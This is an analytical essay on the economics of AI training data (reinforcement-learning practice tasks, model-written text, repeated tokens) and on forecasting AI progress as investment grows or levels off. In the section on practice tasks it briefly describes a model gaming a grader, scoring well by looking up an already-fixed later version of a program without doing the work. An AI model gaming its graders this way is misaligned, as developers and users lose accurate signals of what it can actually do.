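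AI developers are buying a lot of training data. Mercor, a data supplier, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% in a year, and 91% of it came from companies that build AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*).

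Rising sales of training data suggest that it helps, since developers can compare models trained with and without it. But 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that when Chinese developers began running such comparisons and calculating their return, they found messy data and blacklisted some suppliers.

### Practice tasks

Much of the new money goes into practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model that scores the result. For example, the instruction might be to fix a bug, and the grader might run the software's tests. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the successful attempts.

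Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI and found that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Many tasks take place inside a copy of a website or program. SemiAnalysis says a simple copy costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a close copy of a complex product such as Slack. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such environments.

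Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay more per task. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. One training run uses $480 of computation on the task, and five runs use $2,400. Buying a badly made task to save a few hundred dollars could waste all of that computation. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers agree, but the arithmetic is reasonable if developers reuse tasks that often.

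The best evidence of gains comes from subjects where a program can check the answer, mainly mathematics and code. According to SemiAnalysis, the model improved most in these subjects when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one interviewee might discard a task at around 70%. Suppliers therefore have to replace old tasks with harder ones, which probably take experts longer to write.

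Good graders are also hard to make. A model may find a way to score well without doing the work, for instance by looking up a later version of a program where the bug is already fixed. Even popular tests can be faulty. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and that 59.4% of 138 problems checked had serious flaws. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the industry's main bottleneck was keeping quality up while making more tasks.

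### Text that models write

Developers can also have models write training text, which uses computation instead of experts' time. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought this reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and code. Newer experiments show gains on ordinary text too.

Roberts and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of original web pages and versions that a small model had rewritten as mathematical explanations, question-and-answer lists, tables or tutorials. They counted rewriting as part of the computing budget. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest. Rewriting takes up a smaller part of the budget as the model being trained grows, so larger runs can use more rewrites.

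The gains were much bigger in mathematics and code. In the largest runs, models trained only on rewrites had 40% lower prediction error in mathematics and 49% lower in code than models trained only on originals. Some of the improvement probably came from the rewriting model, which had learned from better mathematics and code than the web pages contained.

A second experiment removed most of that advantage. Roberts and colleagues started with only 5 billion tokens of web text, trained the rewriting model on the same text, and gave it a small set of outside examples to learn how to rewrite. Adding its rewrites still worked better than repeating the originals at every model size they tried. But rewrites helped less when the source text was better. The largest run in the study also used only about a fifty-thousandth of the computation behind Grok 4.

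Successive models quickly get worse when they learn from earlier models' output without any outside check, according to experiments cited in *RePro* (2025), a study of how to recycle discarded web text. Generated text leaves out some rare facts and unusual phrasing, so each new model has less of them to learn from. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore argues for keeping generated text tied to the content of a human source.

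In mathematics and code, a developer can generate a thousand solutions and keep only those that pass a test, so mistakes do not build up. Nobody has an equally reliable test for an essay or a legal strategy, so developers have to rely on experts or on other models that may share the same mistakes.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers can also use more computation on the text they already have. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models that saw fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of new text after about

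2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

where the tokens include repeats. This gives about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Five passes at half value are worth 1 + 4 × 0.5, or three times the original text, so the fivefold allowance that Villalobos and colleagues used as their upper limit looks generous for models with 20 tokens per parameter.

With a fixed amount of text, more computation eventually made the models worse. Models with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes through the text, compared with only about 4 for models with 2 billion. However, Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and a better one might delay the decline. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random words from the model during part of its training, which made the text harder to memorise. This helped as much as having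 about 1.3 times as much text.

If the need for text grows 2.2-fold a year, a 1.3-fold gain covers about four months of growth. Better filtering let developers use ordinary web pages, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold, enough to cover about two years. Developers can't make the same discovery again, though they may find other ways to use the text they now discard.

### Does data get cheaper with experience?

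No one seems to have published the cost series needed to calculate a learning rate for training data. Barber and Denain's prices come from a single period and vary tenfold between tasks.

The closest evidence is Mercor's gross margin, which 茄子 reports rose from 27% last year to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company's direct costs fell from 73 cents to 67 cents per dollar of sales, or about 8%, while its sales grew quickly. Experience could explain the drop, but Mercor may also have raised its prices or sold more of its most profitable products.

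A proper estimate would need a stable unit of output. The price per task is unsuitable because tasks get harder as models improve. A better measure would be the cost of the data needed to raise a fixed model's score on a fixed test by a set amount, with the same training computation each time. Researchers would also need each supplier's total output to date and would have to adjust for experts' pay and the price of computation.

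Finally, they would need orders to change for a reason unrelated to cost, as happened during the Second World War. This may have happened again when Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026, which presumably cut Mercor's orders. A researcher with access to Mercor's accounts could check whether its costs then fell more slowly than its competitors' did.

### A floor or a growing industry

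*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data must be the limit in the long run, because the web grows roughly in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially. Buying data might not remove that limit, because the main cost is experts' time, which, like coal, does not get cheaper with use. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If each task keeps taking the same number of expert hours at the same pay, making everything else free would cut the price by only about a third. A sudden rise in demand could also push up experts' pay, as defence spending did for physicists.

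However, suppliers may learn to use fewer expert hours. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, presumably for its own staff rather than its contractors. Suppliers can also spread the cost of a copy of a website over hundreds of tasks. Generated text gets cheaper as computing does, and developers can make as much of it as they can afford.

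The evidence favours this second view for mathematics, code and other work that a program can check. The evidence is much weaker for rare knowledge and for judgements that only experts can assess, where a floor is more plausible. Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 56% by 2030, which would require paying contractors less than 44 cents of each dollar of sales. It could do this by using fewer expert hours or by charging customers more for the same hours.

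Current spending doesn't show whether data is already the bottleneck. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to spend more on data than on computing if it were. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $1 billion a year it discussed spending on practice environments would be about 6% of that expense at an annual rate. Data may therefore not be the bottleneck yet. But spending would also stay low if suppliers couldn't make good tasks any faster, and in that case the shortage would be real.

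## Forecasting AI progress when investment speeds up or slows

Effective compute is spending multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency. Growth rates in doublings per year add up, so

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of price-performance + growth of algorithmic efficiency

The last term depends partly on the first, because developers need computing power to test new methods. Suppose they always use the same share of their computing power for experiments. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows r times as fast as computing power. The crude estimate of r for language models was 0.5 to 0.7. If r is 0.6, the equation becomes

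growth of effective compute = 1.6 × (growth of spending + growth of price-performance)

Capital spending by the large cloud companies has grown 70% a year (0.77 doublings) since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. Price-performance has grown 49% a year (0.58 doublings). Together, these rates give about 1.3 doublings of computing power a year and 2.1 of effective compute.

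By the same arithmetic, the leading developers have gained about 3.8 doublings a year, because the cost of their training runs grew 3.5-fold a year. But they did this partly by running chips for longer and taking a larger share of the world's chip supply, which they can't keep doing until 2032.

### Three cases to 2032

Suppose spending grows 70% a year until 2028, then keeps growing at that rate, stays at its 2028 level, or falls by a third in 2029 and stays there. Price-performance improves by 49% a year in all three cases.

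| Spending after 2028 | Training data | Doublings of effective compute in 2029 | Doublings a year, 2030–2032 | Total gain, 2026–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | Enough | 2.1 | 2.1 | 7,500-fold |
| Grows 70% a year | Short | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1,200-fold |
| Stays level | Enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 250-fold |
| Stays level | Short | 0.6 | 0.6 | 110-fold |
| Falls by a third | Enough | 0 | 0.9 | 130-fold |
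| Falls by a third | Short | 0 | 0.6 | 70-fold |

In the scenario where data is short, each doubling of training computation from 2029 onwards counts as half a doubling, while experiments remain as useful as before. The half is only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much less useful a data shortage would make training computation.

If spending levels off, the pace falls by 57%. This percentage is the same for any r when data is plentiful, because r multiplies both kinds of growth equally. It depends on chips continuing to improve at 49% a year. Epoch AI's range for that rate is 36% to 66%, which would put the pace under level spending between 0.7 and 1.2 doublings a year.

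A one-third cut in spending stops growth in computation for a year, because two-thirds of the money buys almost exactly as much computation as the full budget did a year earlier. Growth then resumes at the pace it would have had with level spending, about a year behind.

The stop would be less abrupt in practice because developers keep using the chips they already own. If they retired none of them, their total computing power would still grow by about 60% in the year of the cut, compared with 150% the year before. Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow down.

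Uninterrupted growth is the least plausible case. The four biggest spenders expect to invest about $730 billion this year. If their spending grew 70% a year, they would invest almost $18 trillion in 2032, about 15% of current world GDP. Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 implies growth of only 37%. If spending kept growing at that rate, effective compute would double about 1.6 times a year.

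Rapid growth in spending also makes a data shortage more likely. The amount of text needed to train a model grows roughly with the square root of the computation used. Between 2028 and 2032, the amount of text needed would grow 6.4-fold if spending kept rising by 70% a year, but only 2.2-fold if spending levelled off.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, can need even more text. Very sparse ones need about six times as many tokens per active parameter as ordinary models (Nesov 2025, *Slowdown After 2028*). Nesov estimates that a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, almost five times the estimated usable stock.

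Researchers may be able to stretch the supply of data, however. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and generated text, both of which are the work of machine-learning researchers. If this is right, research spending would ease part of the data problem, just as it improves algorithms.

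### Years or effort on the horizontal axis

The three cases assume that AI progress depends on effort, but many forecasters plot it against time. The best-known example uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take a person, doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. At that rate, reaching tasks that take a person a month would require about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years. But the paper predicts that limits on computing power will slow the trend somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms will make up part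 of the difference.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use computing power instead of the calendar. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments. If the horizon and computing power have both grown at steady rates, then

growth of horizon = 0.45 × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

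The 0.45 means that doubling training computation without changing methods lengthens the horizon by about 37%. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

To check the first assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share the same methods and differ mainly in how much computation was used to train them. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with computation in roughly a straight line, which flattened slightly among the largest models. The slope was about the same in both families. They don't consider the result decisive because it covers only two families.

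*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts its forecast from METR's trend, then adjusts it downward for slower growth in computing power and staff and upward for AI systems that help with research. In a discussion of the model, a commenter thought a straight line against time would be a better forecast until investment stopped completely or AI sped up research enormously.

The commenter cited the history of chips as evidence. Moore's law fitted poorly against the industry's yearly revenue and investment. It fitted much better against cumulative investment, but slightly better still against calendar years. Allowing three years for investment to take effect made no important difference.

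Someone replied that if a huge change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should bend it. One suggested explanation was that much of the work has to happen in sequence, so extra money can't speed it up, and that other influences roughly cancel out. For example, better chips help engineers design the next ones, but further improvements get harder to find. Another participant thought chips were the wrong comparison, because manufacturers learn by producing, while a model's horizon depends on the scale of the inputs used to make it. The participant therefore saw effective compute as the natural variable to plot the horizon against.

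The chip data give little support to either side. The commenter stopped at about 2010, when the original form of Moore's law ended. Until then the industry's effort had grown steadily enough for Sahal's result to apply, so almost any steadily growing quantity would have fitted well. Calendar years could fit slightly better simply because of errors in the investment figures. The commenter expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but only because investors slowed their spending when Moore's law ended. In that case slower progress would have caused the slowdown in spending.

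During steady growth the two axes give the same forecast, because each year brings the same number of doublings of computing power. They separate when spending changes:

- **If spending levels off**, computing power bought each year grows by 0.58 doublings instead of 1.34. On the effort axis, the horizon's doubling time eventually lengthens from 7 months to about 16. On the calendar axis, it stays at 7.
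- **If spending speeds up** from 70% a year to 100%, the effort axis shortens the doubling time only to about 6 months.

A slowdown would therefore test the two views much better than a further boom. If half the progress depended on the passage of time and half on effort, roughly as in the wartime factories, keeping spending constant would lengthen the doubling time to about 10 months.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

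Nesov's forecast covers the largest training systems, whose computing power grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Building one cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and an estimated $22–28 billion in 2026. Nesov thinks a $140 billion system in 2028 is just about plausible. On the same trend, the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, more than the four biggest cloud companies plan to invest in total this year.

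Nesov expects growth to fall to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which computing gets cheaper, unless a transformative commercial success pays for such systems. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years, or 19 at the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured more recently.

A commenter on Nesov's post multiplied the growth in chip production by the improvement in chips to estimate growth of 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 17 years. Another pointed out that chip makers need sales to pay for research, so price-performance might also improve more slowly.

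Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI systems reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they reach it seven years later than on the calendar trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years.

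If they account for the levelling off among the largest models, their forecast puts a one-week horizon seven years late instead of two. Allowing for OpenAI's growing staff makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Both slowdown forecasts leave out the possibility that AI systems do most of the research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes it. In this model, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly. People work only on the research tasks that AI can't do. Once AI does half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining one, and once it does 99%, a hundred times as many. This extra effort offsets the slower growth in computing power, and the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

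That result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, most of which are educated guesses. METR assumes that software efficiency is already improving fivefold a year, well above estimates of 2.1- to 2.8-fold for training. METR can't test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. METR thinks dates after 2036 would require progress to "hit a wall", with computing power and staff growing more slowly from about 2030 and developers finding nothing new worth spending money on.

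*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production* who now works at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil disagrees with people who expect it much sooner mainly about the software-only singularity, in which better AI systems improve their successors without more chips. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, puts it above 50%. If Kokotajlo is right, levelling off investment in 2028 might do little to slow AI.

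Erdil now forecasts much earlier dates than he used to. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu discussed why artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take another three decades. AGI and full automation are not necessarily the same milestone, but the change is large even if they differ.

### Most recent forecasts were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

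| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

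Todd's two benchmark forecasts were already more optimistic than most. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

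Forecasts missed in both directions. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. In a separate Epoch AI survey about 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

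Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd assumed a pace about halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also underrated small improvements at the bottom of a scale. On a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasters who expect a slowdown simply because growth has been fast. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when investment stops growing, because spending kept rising throughout those 18 months. Nesov and Whitfill et al. mostly expect the slowdown to begin around 2028 or later, so Todd's results don't contradict them.

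But the speed-up is some evidence that progress isn't strictly proportional to computing power, because growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips slowed after 2023 while AI progress accelerated. The leading developers may have avoided the slowdown by taking a larger share of the chips. They also found a new use for computing power in reinforcement learning, which may have given them another set of easy gains.

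### What would settle the disagreement

A good test needs a change in investment that AI progress did not cause. If investors leave because new models disappoint them, progress and spending will slow together, whether progress depends on investment or only on time. A credit crunch that began elsewhere in the economy, or an interruption in chip supplies, would be more informative. Wartime production is useful evidence for the same reason, because the fighting drove it rather than falling costs.

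Suppose such a shock keeps spending flat from 2028. If the horizon's doubling time then lengthened towards 16 months but the horizon's relationship to effective compute stayed the same, that would support the view that progress depends on effort. If the doubling time were still about seven months several years later, that would support the view that progress depends on calendar time. If the doubling time shortened without faster growth in computing power, that would support Kokotajlo's view that AI research can speed itself up.

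It might take a few years to find out which forecast is right. Whitfill and colleagues think algorithmic progress adjusts to slower growth in computing power within months. A commenter on Nesov's post expects a sharp slowdown in computing power by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. Estimates of the horizon have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Once progress has adjusted, the 7-month and 16-month forecasts differ by a factor of almost four after two years, which should be enough to tell them apart.
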